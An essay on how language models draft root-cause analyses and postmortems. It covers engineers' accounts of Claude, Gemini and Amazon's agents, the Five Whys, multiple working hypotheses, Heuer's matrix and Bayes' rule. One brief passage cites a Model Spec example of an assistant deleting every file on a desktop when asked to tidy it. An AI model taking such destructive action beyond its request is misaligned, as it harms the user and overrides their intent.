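# How a language model should explain the causes of failures

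## What a causal explanation of a failure contains

When a website goes down, a train derails or a patient gets the wrong drug, somebody has to explain why. Engineers call the event an incident. Root cause analysis (RCA) means tracing the incident from its symptoms back to its causes, and a postmortem is the written review that follows once service is restored. Until recently, people did all of this themselves. Language models now write many of the first drafts, and engineers who rely on those drafts have begun to describe the mistakes in them.

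Alex Palcuie's job at Anthropic is to keep the company's language model, Claude, running, and he uses Claude to do it. In March 2026 he gave a talk called *Can Claude Fix Itself?* at QCon London, a software conference. In an interview published alongside the programme (QCon London, 2026), he wrote that the model sometimes finds a problem faster than he can and sometimes feels like "an overconfident junior".

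Palcuie's main example involves failures of the KV cache. A model like Claude produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token it processes, it computes a pair of vectors that it will need again for every later token. Those vectors never change, so the servers keep them in memory, in the KV cache. The cache can run to gigabytes and breaks easily. When it breaks, the servers have to process whole prompts again from the beginning, which takes a lot of computing power that nobody had set aside. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when the errors appear, and then both fall together.

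Each time he asked Claude about such a graph, he got the same diagnosis, that request volume had gone up and he should add servers to fix a capacity problem. He had corrected it "six, seven times". He could add the correction to Claude's file of standing instructions, but he expected that to fix this one confusion and leave the other 99. He said a new colleague would immediately believe the diagnosis and go looking for servers, when it was the cache that needed repair.

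The postmortems had a related fault. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's chat channel, the transcript of the video call and a template, and gets back what he calls an "80% story", which is readable and convincing. He also says it is "really bad at root causes". The draft jumps to one cause and stops. This is one engineer's testimony about the models he had in early 2026, and it gives no error rate. But he had seen that outage many times and knew what the graph meant, and most readers of a draft lack that experience.

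### The parts of an explanation

Claude's wrong answer about the cache had most of the parts that a causal explanation needs, which is why it was persuasive.

The explanation had a symptom (the errors that users were getting), a timeline (requests and errors rose at the same moment), and a candidate cause (a shortage of servers). A candidate cause becomes a hypothesis when the writer states it so that some observation could count against it. "More users than usual sent prompts after nine o'clock" is a hypothesis because somebody can count the users, but "The system was under stress" is too vague to be one.

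The next part is the mechanism, the chain of steps by which the cause produces the symptom. In Claude's account of the graph, more prompts arrive from outside, the servers fall behind and requests fail. In Palcuie's, the servers lose their cache and reprocess prompts they already had, so the work doubles even if no more people are using the service. Both mechanisms produce the same two lines on the graph, but only the first requires more incoming prompts. Writing out the steps shows this difference, which the term "capacity problem" leaves out.

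Contributing factors are conditions that made the failure possible, more likely or worse, but would not have caused it on their own. A root cause is whatever investigators name as the origin of the failure, and people who study accidents disagree about whether a failure has a single root cause.

Investigators use a counterfactual test to decide whether something belongs in the explanation. They ask whether the failure would have happened without it. Lawyers use much the same test when they ask whether an injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. The test gives a sensible first answer in the cache incident. If the cache had survived, the servers would not have been flooded with repeated work, and the errors would not have followed.

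But the capacity shortage passes the test too. If Anthropic had kept twice as many servers idle that day, the spare servers might have absorbed the extra work, and perhaps nobody would have noticed that the cache was gone. So the shortage can fairly be called a contributing factor, but Claude was wrong to treat it as the origin of the outage. Many other factors also pass the test, including some that readers don't want in a postmortem, such as the decision to launch the product.

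Asking whether the failure would have happened without a particular fault can also miss real causes. If two faults occur at once and either would have brought the service down, removing one leaves the failure in place, so neither seems to matter when considered separately. An investigator who suspects this has to ask what would have happened without both, and then look at the mechanism to see what each was doing.

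The test is also hard to apply in practice because it concerns events that never took place, so somebody has to find a stand-in for them. This could be servers that did not receive the change, if there are any, or the same hour last week. Palcuie favours the most direct substitute: if Claude suggests that a recent release is to blame, and undoing the release is easy, engineers can undo it and see whether the errors go down. A recovery after that is good evidence but not proof, because undoing a release often restarts the servers, which fixes many other problems, and a surge of users may have ended in the meantime.

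### During the incident and afterwards

That advice suits a draft written while the service is still failing. The reader wants to know what to do next, and a wrong guess wastes only a few minutes if the action is reversible.

In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the engineer Sachin Malhotra describes how another team at the company diagnoses failures quickly by using Claude as the first responder when the system for automatically testing and merging code breaks down. About half of Claude's first analyses arrive within 14 minutes of the start of an incident, and the quickest ones name the root cause within four. In one example, someone reported at ten at night that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that the tests had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that activates a piece of code) that morning, and that turning it off again would be safe.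 A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Malhotra adds that Claude is sometimes wrong at first, and that either of the engineers on the channel can redirect it.

A postmortem is written after the service is back, so an extra hour spent checking a cause doesn't delay the recovery. People read it months later to decide what to rebuild, and increasingly other models read it too. Palcuie warns that if unchecked drafts spread through a company there is "a loss of truth", and he says he has seen it happen. His team tells Claude to insert a "todo" for a human wherever it is not certain, and nobody treats the postmortem as official until people have resolved every todo. He thinks the model has some ability, though imperfect, to notice its own doubt.

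Malhotra's team handles its records more loosely. Claude adds each resolved incident to a running file of lessons on its own, and begins every new investigation by reading that file. Recent incidents are often a good guide to the next one, but a wrong cause in the file could become the first hypothesis next time. One entry, "query the data first, then theorize", is sound advice that Claude recorded after Malhotra had assumed something from a configuration file before looking at the measurements.

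### How thin evidence becomes a fluent story

Language models learn to write by predicting text, including a great many incident reports. These reports tend to describe a change, a rise in errors, and an engineer who found the fault and fixed it. People mostly write them once they know the cause, so reports of unexplained failures are probably scarce. Given a graph and a list of recent releases, a model can continue the pattern with whatever cause usually comes next. The way it generates text doesn't ensure that each claim rests on an observation from the incident at hand, so its explanation may lack groundedness, which is the degree to which the evidence an explanation cites supports its claims.

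When people ask for a draft using a template with a root cause heading, they encourage the model to fill it in. But the model can work only from what people wrote down or machines recorded. Palcuie gives the example of a ten-year-old system whose backup database nobody has tested. Only a few engineers remember why, and the reason isn't in the chat log, so the draft either omits it or substitutes a plausible one.

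Grounding matters because a badly grounded story can still read well. Palcuie's best case for Claude shows how this can happen. On New Year's Eve the service was returning internal errors, and he asked Claude to take a look. Claude found an unhandled exception in the code that processes images. That code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude pulled some of the failing requests and found that each carried exactly 22 images. It traced them to about 200 accounts that had all started sending 22 images that night. It then checked when those accounts had signed up and found that they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 with the same email template. The other 3,800 had been unused since December 28. Claude concluded that this was fraud and said to stop looking at the errors. Palcuie says that he would have filed a bug report and gone no further.

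That explanation is stranger than "you need more servers", but it had better evidence. Each step came from a query that an engineer could rerun, while the capacity explanation came from two lines on a graph that moved together. Someone who read only the finished paragraphs would have little basis for choosing between the explanations, and might reasonably prefer the more ordinary one.

Palcuie explains the contrast with a scheme from a US Air Force colonel, who divided a pilot's decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Palcuie rates Claude as superhuman at observing, which involves searching a system's telemetry (its logs, metrics and request traces). The cache diagnosis failed at orienting, or working out what the observations mean. A draft may therefore explain a failure poorly even when its evidence is excellent.

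### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish a document describing how their models should behave. Neither presents its document as a guide to explaining incidents, so readers have to reason from general principles about what it implies for a postmortem.

The current text of *Claude's Constitution* describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic calls the document the final authority on them and uses it in training, but concedes that Claude might not always live up to it and promises to be open about the gaps. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action. If he is right, how Claude treats an uncertain cause depends largely on whether a general disposition carries over to an engineer's late-night request.

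OpenAI's Model Spec gives more guidance on uncertainty. The company issued a new version on October 29, 2026, and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the guidance around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. When a model drafts an explanation of an incident, this seems to require it to separate what the telemetry shows from what it has inferred. It also seems to call for calibration, a match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true. The model and whoever is directing it are left to decide how many hypotheses to list and when to stop looking.

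OpenAI's new Model Spec is most relevant to explaining failures when the failure is the model's own. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that, under the Spec's section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible. This clearly applies to an AI agent that has deleted the wrong files and must account for it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separated misaligned goals, as when a user asks for a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes every file on it, from execution errors, as when the assistant understands the task but gives the wrong dose of a medicine. It listed expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the damage from execution errors. The 2026 version puts both under failures originating with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, and he has a point when it comes to explaining an agent's mistake, because misunderstanding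 a request and carrying it out badly require different fixes.

These are statements of intent in any case. OpenAI says its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (quoted in Cornelißen).

### An invented incident

Real outages come with thousands of details, so it helps to have a small invented one to argue over.

A company that runs a chat service releases a new version of the software at 08:40. At 08:50 an engineer, whose name is in the change log, changes a setting. At 09:00 the service slows down, and requests to the back end, the servers that do the work behind the chat window, triple.

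The service also has a cache, which stores results so that the back end doesn't have to compute them again. The dashboard normally shows the hit rate, which is the share of lookups for which the cache has a stored result. This morning the hit rate is missing because the query for it timed out.

The engineers have three hypotheses:

- **H1, a traffic surge.** More people are using the service, or the same people are using it more, and the extra requests are theirs.
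- **H2, a cache failure.** The cache has stopped supplying results, so the back end is computing what it used to look up.
- **H3, the release causing retries.** Something in the 08:40 release makes requests fail or take too long, and the software sends them again, so that one message from one user turns into several requests.

Any of the three could triple the back-end requests and slow the service. None of them yet involves the setting that the engineer changed at 08:50.

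Experienced people would want different things from a language model's draft explanation of a failure. Some want one likely cause and an action to go with it, because users are waiting. Others want the draft to include the competing explanations and the observations that would distinguish them. They worry about what medical researchers call premature closure, which is accepting an explanation before checking the reasonable alternatives. A third group thinks it is a mistake to look for a single cause. Palcuie sounds like one of them when he says that "it was never the rollout" and that the explanation lies in all the company processes that let the incident happen. Whichever approach they prefer, people also disagree about whether the draft should name the engineer and whether it should blame anyone.

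## The case for naming one likely cause quickly

When an engineer opens the draft explanation of the invented incident at 09:10, the service is slow, users are waiting, and there is time to try one thing. People who favour naming a single likely cause think the draft should help the engineer choose what to try.

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, measure outages in "Bad Customer Minutes". Carlesso and Medrano Llamas write in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (2026) that the engineers try to stop the harm "often before we even know why it broke", and leave the root cause and the postmortem for later. They choose from a short, fixed list of actions, such as undoing a release, restarting the software, moving traffic elsewhere or adding capacity. An explanation drafted for these engineers needs only enough diagnosis for them to choose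 an action.

An engineer can sensibly act on that diagnosis even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a full investigation would restore the service in T minutes, undoing the release and watching the result takes r minutes, and the release is to blame with probability p. Investigating first means an outage of T minutes. Undoing the release first means an average outage of r + (1 − p)T minutes, since the investigation is still needed if the guess was wrong. The guess is therefore worth trying whenever r is less than pT. If undoing the release takes five minutes and an investigation takes an hour, the guess has to be right only a little more than one time in twelve.

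A wrong guess can also narrow the search. In the simulated outage that Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe, Google's Gemini model recommended a restart, which failed. Gemini then identified this as the only job failing in its group of machines, which suggested that the fault was in the job's code or settings rather than the machines. It looked at recent changes and within two minutes found a logic error in a configuration update. This was a demonstration by a company promoting its own tool, but engineers do often learn from failed fixes in this way.

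Listing several causes also takes more of the reader's attention. CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, published an account by a two-person reliability team at STCLab, a company that manages online traffic. The team's model investigates each alert and posts a summary, which engineers read in under two minutes. The same first pass took them 15 to 20 minutes by hand. About 40% of the investigations involve known patterns with an obvious cause, and for those a list of alternatives would mostly waste the reader's time. STCLab didn't compare summaries that name one cause with summaries that list three, so we can't tell from its figures how much attention a list would take.

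### When the cheap test misleads

The arithmetic applies when undoing the change is safe and the engineer can tell whether it worked, as is often the case. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that engineers handled 15.2% of incidents by undoing a change to code or configuration, and calls this efficient when a change triggered the incident.

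But Carlesso and Medrano Llamas warn that undoing a release may be unsafe while a service is receiving new configuration. The result can also be hard to interpret. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how engineers respond to incidents, describes a responder who began to restore the previous version but gave up because that version seemed broken too. The cache still held bad data from the new version. In the invented incident, if the 08:40 release had filled the cache with unusable entries, undoing it would leave the service slow, and the engineers might wrongly rule out the release as the cause.

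The opposite mistake is possible too. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a service whose reported response time rose by about 300% during a release, so its owner undid the release. The service hadn't slowed down. The release included a new version of a measuring library, which timed its own routine calls as if they were users' requests. Removing that version would presumably have brought the reported time back down, and the owner would have had good reason to think the fix had worked.

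A draft that names one cause can partly guard against a wrong guess by adding what the engineer should see if the guess is right. For example, "Undo the 08:40 release; repeated requests should fall within five minutes" is more useful than "the release is the root cause" and only a few words longer.

### The Five Whys

Undoing a release may end an outage without explaining it. The Five Whys, a method from Toyota's factories, is the best-known way to get from a symptom to a single deeper cause. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *5 Whys* gives the standard example from Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system. A machine stopped because an overload blew its fuse. The overload happened because a bearing wasn't getting enough lubrication. The pump was delivering too little lubricant because its shaft had been worn down by metal scrap, which got in because there was no strainer. If a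 manager stopped at the first answer and only replaced the fuse, the new one would soon blow too.

The procedure is simple:

1. State the problem narrowly.
2. Ask why it happened, and answer from observation.
3. Treat that answer as the new problem and ask again.
4. Stop at a cause that somebody can remove, so that the problem doesn't come back.
5. Read the chain upwards, joining the steps with "therefore", to check that each one produces the next.

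The number of whys can vary. In Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026), Mark Graban, who writes about Toyota's methods, counts seven steps in Ohno's example after splitting the answers that combine two. He thinks Ohno still stopped too soon, because somebody should have asked why the strainer was missing. He also jokes that with enough whys you end up blaming Congress, so the questioning can go too far.

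The table below applies the method to the invented incident, starting with why back-end requests tripled at 09:00. The answers below the first row are made up, but an engineer might give any of them.

| | Starting from H1 | Starting from H2 | Starting from H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why? | More people are sending messages. | The cache has stopped supplying results. | The software is sending each request several times. |
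| Why? | A big customer gave all its staff access this morning. | The cache ran out of memory and dropped its entries. | Requests time out before the back end can answer. |
| Why? | Its contract lets it do so without notice. | The entries had been growing for months. | The 08:40 release shortened the time limit. |
| Why? | The standard contract has no clause about notice. | No alert watches the cache's memory. | Developers tested the release on a quiet system. |
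| Why? | Operations staff never see the contracts. | The cache is older than the company's rule on alerts. | The company has no test under realistic load. |

The three chains end in a contract, a missing alert and a missing test, and each gives the company something sensible to fix. All three pass the "therefore" check, which can find a gap within a chain but not a wrong starting point. The first answer almost entirely determines where a chain ends, and at 09:10 the engineers don't know which first answer is true. The dashboard doesn't show the cache's hit rate, which would help them find out.

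A language model can fill in any of the columns in seconds. Ohno told people to go and look at the machine before answering. For a model, the nearest equivalent is querying the telemetry at each step. Without those queries, asking "why?" four more times makes the explanation longer and more convincing but adds no evidence for it.

### Card's criticism and the defenders' reply

The patient-safety researcher Alan Card argued in 2017 that healthcare should stop using the Five Whys to investigate incidents, though he thought it could still be useful in the classroom. His example was a patient who received another patient's medicine. One chain of answers runs from an unchecked wristband, through a broken wristband printer, to the printer's poor design. A second, equally reasonable chain ends with how the hospital buys equipment. A third starts with two patients with similar names in one room and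 works back through a staff shortage and a norovirus outbreak to a culture of cutting corners. Card's full diagram of the incident had more than 75 causes and contributing factors, and an investigator who followed a single chain would pick only one of them to fix.

Card also objected to the assumption that the last answer is the best place to act. If staff physically couldn't give a medicine without checking the wristband, the printer's design would matter much less. This seems right, and it applies to outages too. A limit on how many times the software can resend a request would help the chat service whatever the company does about its testing.

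Health bodies have since become more cautious about the method but have not dropped it. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) recommends it only for a "very superficial review" and describes it as unsuitable as a main technique for investigating patient-safety incidents in complex systems. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *5 Whys* still offers a template, but warns that a problem may have several root causes and that people who see different parts of a system may answer differently.

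Mark Galley, who teaches root cause analysis and defends the five whys, accepts in *Top Criticisms of the 5-Why Approach* that three people will produce three chains. He says that if all the chains are accurate, they fit together into one larger map, and that five whys are only an early phase of an investigation. That works for Card's hospital, where the printer could be broken and the ward short of nurses on the same day. It doesn't help much with the chat service at 09:10, where the chains are mostly competing explanations and somebody has to find out which is true before adding it to a map. Galley's reply also gives up the single cause, which made the method attractive to a reader in a hurry.

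The stronger reply predates Card's article and comes from Ballé (2012), who says in *The Five Whys* that most of the work comes before the first why. The team lists the factors that could be responsible and tests them one at a time. In his example, Art Smalley, then working in a Toyota engine plant, tested more than ten factors before he found that bacteria in the lubricating liquid were causing defects. Only then did his supervisor ask why the liquid was contaminated. Ballé admits that someone who knew Ohno's machine less well could have answered differently and reached another conclusion. He also says he can't recall more than a dozen really insightful Five Whys analyses, after years of visiting factories two or three times a week.

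If Ballé is right, the method is a good way to investigate more deeply once you know where to look. It would then be a poor template for a model's first draft, which usually lacks the testing he describes.

### How Anthropic and Amazon use models on call

Some companies now have models do much of that testing before an engineer arrives. Claude is a first responder at Anthropic, where it produces its first analysis in a median of 14 minutes by running several subagents at once, each checking a different source, and combining their findings into one report.

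Claude also draws on its running file of lessons, where each entry records what happened, the root cause, the fix and anything surprising. So Malhotra says its first hypothesis "starts with what has happened recently". When a pattern appears often enough, the team adds it to the standing instructions for investigations.

STCLab's team ran a controlled comparison on one alert to test how much written guidance can help. When the model had notes about the system and its known errors, it recognised the pattern in three or four queries and used the rest of its budget for verification. Without the notes, it pursued three different hypotheses over more than 20 steps.

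The danger is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the first explanation. Suppose Claude wrongly records that a release caused an outage. At the next similar outage, Claude suspects a release first, an engineer rolls it back, and the service recovers for some other reason. Claude then blames a release in a second entry. After a few rounds, the pattern looks frequent enough to become a standing instruction, although every entry results from the first mistake. Malhotra doesn't report this happening. To prevent it, somebody would have to record whether and how each cause was confirmed, and count only the confirmed ones.

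*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives a similar account from Amazon's Kiro team, which runs the service behind the company's coding assistant. An alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with "every competing hypothesis ruled out". But the diagnosis still left two possible causes, a production bug or a problem with capacity scaling, and the engineer had to decide which to pursue. Leaving both open looks like the right decision if the evidence went no further.

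The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, so those calls can't make an outage worse. In another of Somarouthu's cases, an alarm looked like a shortage of capacity for an entire model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two isolated groups of servers. The quotas were uneven, but a quick guess would have been "add capacity", the same wrong answer Palcuie kept getting about his cache.

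The Kiro team has also had trouble with memory. Its system for capturing lessons once accepted whatever text was pending. Engineers now review the library of instructions much as they review code.

In both accounts, a company describes its own product using examples it chose. Anthropic reports how fast the first analysis arrives but not how often it is right.

A test by another vendor gives some outside support for asking a model for one cause once the evidence is ready. In *The hard part of AI root cause analysis*, Sivko (2026) gave eleven models the same prepared evidence about one failure and asked each for the root cause, the chain of effects and the immediate fix. Somebody had deliberately slowed the network between a service and its database, which made the database look slow. Ten models found the cause. Five of them also gave a complete fix, four made smaller mistakes, and one proposed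 a fix that wouldn't run. The eleventh model blamed the database. Sivko had made sure that the answer was in the prompt, which isn't guaranteed in a real outage.

Faster investigation also weakens the argument for guessing. If an agent cuts the investigation from an hour to 15 minutes, a five-minute rollback is worth trying first only if the guess has more than a one in three chance of being right.

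### What this view concedes

People who use models this way don't usually claim that the first cause named belongs in the permanent record. When Claude labels something the root cause, Palcuie replies that it has found three possible ones. The case for speed is also weak when an action is hard to reverse, such as deleting data or moving a database, because a wrong guess can do far more harm than wasting five minutes.

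Even a successful fix may not identify the cause. In one incident in *Failures and Fixes*, a configuration change turned on new code, which sent more traffic to a back-end service than it could handle. Engineers dealt with the overload by adding capacity. "Add capacity" was good advice during the incident, but a postmortem that inferred the cause from the fix would leave out the configuration change.

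Carlesso and Medrano Llamas want to feed past postmortems back into Gemini to help it with future outages. If the first guess goes into those documents unchecked, the next engineer will get it from Gemini as a lesson from a past outage.

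## The case for keeping competing explanations open

*The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), by the geologist Thomas Chamberlin, describes how people come to accept an unchecked guess. Somebody offers a premature explanation, holds it as a tentative theory, adopts it, and ends up with a "ruling theory" that determines which facts he looks for. Chamberlin blamed the parental affection people feel for explanations they have thought of, which leads them to dwell on the facts that fit and neglect the others while believing that they are being careful. A language model presumably doesn't feel this affection, but the first cause it names becomes part of the text it goes on to continue, which might have a similar effect.

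Chamberlin's remedy was to work out every reasonable explanation at the start, so that no single one became the favourite. Each explanation also suggests its own tests, which lead the investigator to look in places they would have missed with only one theory.

He expected several of the explanations to survive, because causes often combine. His example was the basins of the Great Lakes. Rivers had cut valleys there, ice had deepened them, and the earth's crust had sagged underneath. Geologists who championed any one of these causes had good evidence for it but were wrong to think it was enough. The task was to estimate how much each had contributed.

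Chamberlin acknowledged that someone who keeps weighing several explanations may vacillate, and that in practical matters a quick decision with some error is often better than a precise one that comes late. This considerably supports the engineers who want to undo the release at 09:10.

### Ruling explanations out

Keeping several hypotheses open is only useful if someone tries to rule them out. *Strong Inference* (1964), by the biophysicist John Platt, argued that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing faster than other sciences because their researchers did this systematically. They wrote down the alternative hypotheses, devised an experiment in which every possible result would exclude at least one of them, ran it, and repeated the process with the hypotheses that remained. For example, the structure of DNA that Watson and Crick proposed in 1953 left open whether its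 two strands separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled the strands with isotopes of different density and showed that they separate.

An engineer who worked this way would choose each query by which explanations it could rule out. In the invented incident, a traffic surge (H1), a cache failure (H2) and a release causing retries (H3) could each triple back-end requests, so looking at the graph of those requests again would rule out none of them. Counting distinct users could come close to ruling out H1.

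*Strong Inference: Rationale or Inspiration?*, a later assessment of Platt's article, records severe criticism of its history and philosophy and of how it idealised certain fields. A more practical difficulty with outages is that engineers can rarely rule out a cause completely, and more often learn only that it has become unlikely. For example, a flood of retries might lower a cache's hit rate a little, so a low hit rate wouldn't strictly rule out H3.

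The first list of possible causes may also omit the right one. *A Holistic View of AI-driven Network Incident Management* (Hamadanian, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a failure at Google, which at the time ran two long-distance networks, B2 and B4. During an upgrade, a temporary inconsistency in the configuration led the software that directs traffic to conclude, wrongly, that B4 had failed. The software moved all of B4's traffic to B2, which became overloaded and lost data. Someone who saw only the lost data would suspect a broken device or a rise in traffic. An engineer would check both explanations, find B2 overloaded and B4 carrying nothing, and drop them for a hypothesis that nobody had reason to propose at the start.

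### Premature closure in medicine

Hamadanian and colleagues compare this cycle to a doctor's work. Doctors list the conditions that could produce a patient's symptoms, called a differential diagnosis, and choose tests to tell them apart. Doctors have also studied what happens when someone stops this process too early.

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon studied 100 diagnostic errors involving internists. They found the cases through autopsies that contradicted the diagnosis, hospitals' quality checks and voluntary reports. They reviewed the records and, where they could, interviewed the people involved. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. They sorted the causes into "no fault", faults in the system and faults in thinking. Premature closure was the most common fault in thinking.

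This doesn't prove that stopping early is dangerous, though it is often taken as proof, because the study included only errors. It left out every doctor who settled on the first diagnosis and was right. AHRQ PSNet's *Possible Probable Sure Wrong*, a commentary from the US agency for healthcare quality, puts typical estimates of the diagnostic error rate at 10% to 15%. Most diagnoses are therefore correct, presumably including many quick ones. The commentary also warns about hindsight bias, which is judging an outcome as more foreseeable than it was because you know it happened. Reviewers who know that a diagnosis was wrong can easily see the alternatives that the doctor should have considered.

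Doctors' safeguards against misdiagnosis seem useful for drafting an explanation of a failure. Ely, Graber and Croskerry recommend checklists for cases that feel familiar, because doctors become overconfident in those cases. Some of their checklists name "must-not-miss" diagnoses, which are worth checking even when they are improbable. For a chat service, the equivalents might include an attack or the loss of users' data.

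### Heuer's matrix

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, gave intelligence analysts a procedure for keeping competing explanations open. He thought most analysts pick the answer they suspect, stop if the evidence fits it, and miss that most of the same evidence also fits other answers. The eight steps in his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* need little change to be used on an outage.

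In Heuer's method, the analyst lists the hypotheses before judging them, preferably with colleagues from different backgrounds. Heuer insists on distinguishing disproved hypotheses from unproven ones. In 1998 American intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test a nuclear weapon, and then India tested one. Heuer argued that a country hiding its preparations wouldn't have given much indication. Similarly, finding no evidence of a cache failure doesn't count against that explanation if the dashboard doesn't show the hit rate.

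Next, the analyst lists the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything that should be visible but isn't. They then draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Suppose that by 09:20 someone has counted the distinct users and found no more than on an ordinary morning.

| Evidence | H1, traffic surge | H2, cache failure | H3, release causing retries |
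|---|---|---|---|
| The service slowed at 09:00 | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Back-end requests tripled | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The number of distinct users is flat | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Cache hit rate | No reading | No reading | No reading |

The analyst fills in the table row by row, asking how each piece of evidence bears on all the hypotheses before going on to the next. People are most likely to skip this step, which shows why the first row is useless for choosing a cause: a slow service is expected under all three hypotheses. Heuer compares this to a fever, from which a doctor learns that the patient is ill but little about which illness it is. Ten more rows like it would make H1 look very well supported, but they would support H2 and H3 equally.

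The flat user count, by contrast, is discriminating evidence, meaning an observation much more likely under one hypothesis than under its rivals. Heuer advises basing the judgement on a few rows like this.

In the fourth step, the analyst moves rows that don't help distinguish between the hypotheses to a separate list and rewords hypotheses that have turned out to be vague. H1 needs rewording because it covers both more people using the service and the same people using it more, and a flat user count is strong evidence only against the first.

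The analyst then reads down the columns, looking for evidence against each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the fewest marks against it is probably the most likely, however many marks the others have in their favour. Here H2 and H3 tie because neither has a mark against it, while H1 has one.

In the last three steps, the analyst rechecks the few items of evidence on which that answer depends, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and states in advance which future observations would change the ranking. Heuer adds that the matrix shouldn't determine the conclusion. If an analyst disagrees with the result, the rows are probably missing some consideration.

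### Does the method work?

Governments widely adopted structured techniques like this one after the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, though there was little evidence that they worked. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports favourably on a 2000 experiment by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, which found a significant advantage for structured hypothesis testing over less formal approaches. RAND's later review, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), found that such techniques had received little systematic evaluation. A summary of the review notes that Folker found the advantage in only one of his two tests.

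Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in Heuer's method and told them to use it. The other half worked however they liked. Every analyst had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given 12 facts about him, how common each fact was in each tribe, and the tribes' shares of the population. The correct answer, calculated using probability theory, was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

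Nine of the 25 trained analysts answered correctly, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Training made no real difference to accuracy, but it did change how people worked, though not always for the better. Twenty of the trained analysts considered which facts helped distinguish between the tribes, compared with eight of the untrained. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 untrained, and 20 trained analysts ended with at least two tribes tied.

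Heuer's procedure has no step for estimating how probable each hypothesis is to begin with. In the puzzle, multiplying the likelihoods of the 12 facts without accounting for population narrowly favors the Acanda, who are only 5% of the people. Even a diligent analyst could therefore get the answer wrong.

*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) looked at the probabilities that the same 50 people gave, so it is not a second experiment. The one clear benefit of training was that analysts judged better how useful each fact was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with actual usefulness, against 0.17 for untrained analysts. But their probabilities were no more accurate, and the four they each gave added up to 177% on average, against 154% for the untrained. Rescaling everyone's probabilities to add up to 100% removed about a third of the error.

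They also object to counting only the evidence against a hypothesis. Suppose four observations strongly support hypothesis A and one strongly contradicts it, while hypothesis B has almost no support and one mild contradiction. The method ranks B higher. That would make sense if one contrary observation could refute A, but few hypotheses about particular events can be refuted that way.

Coulthart's 2017 review judged the analysis of competing hypotheses effective and the evidence for it credible. Mandel and colleagues reply that the studies behind this verdict were small and their results equivocal. One of them, with 24 people, found that the method reduced bias in novices but not in experienced analysts. Heuer claimed less for the method than his admirers do. He said it offers a sound process and a record that lets colleagues see where they disagree, but he didn't promise correct answers.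 He later suggested that it was most useful for groups, but Dhami and colleagues didn't test it with groups.

The better defence, I would say on Heuer's behalf if he needed an advocate, is that the puzzle supplied all four hypotheses.

Almost everybody listed all the hypotheses, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method helps people think of a cause they would otherwise have missed, which is the concern with premature closure. Dhami and colleagues answer that real problems are messier, and that a method which fails on a tidy puzzle is unlikely to do better on them. That is a fair point about weighing evidence, but it doesn't show whether the method helps people come up with hypotheses.

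Later work hasn't shown a clear benefit from the full procedure. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested it on 227 people with evidence of varying reliability. Wilcox and Mandel's *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covered six experiments and found little or no overall benefit and possibly some harm, though parts of the method might help. Mandel helped run several of these experiments, so the review isn't an independent check on them.

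A model drafting an explanation should keep the table's rows and columns, which seem to help people recognise evidence that favours one explanation over another. It should replace the count of contradictions with a measure that uses all the evidence and each explanation's starting probability.

### The invented incident in numbers

Heuer himself mentions the replacement. Instead of "consistent" or "inconsistent", the analyst can write in each cell how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. This figure is the likelihood. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each hypothesis:

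P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence E. If E is equally likely under every hypothesis, the likelihoods cancel and the probabilities don't change. This is why the slow service doesn't help in choosing a cause.

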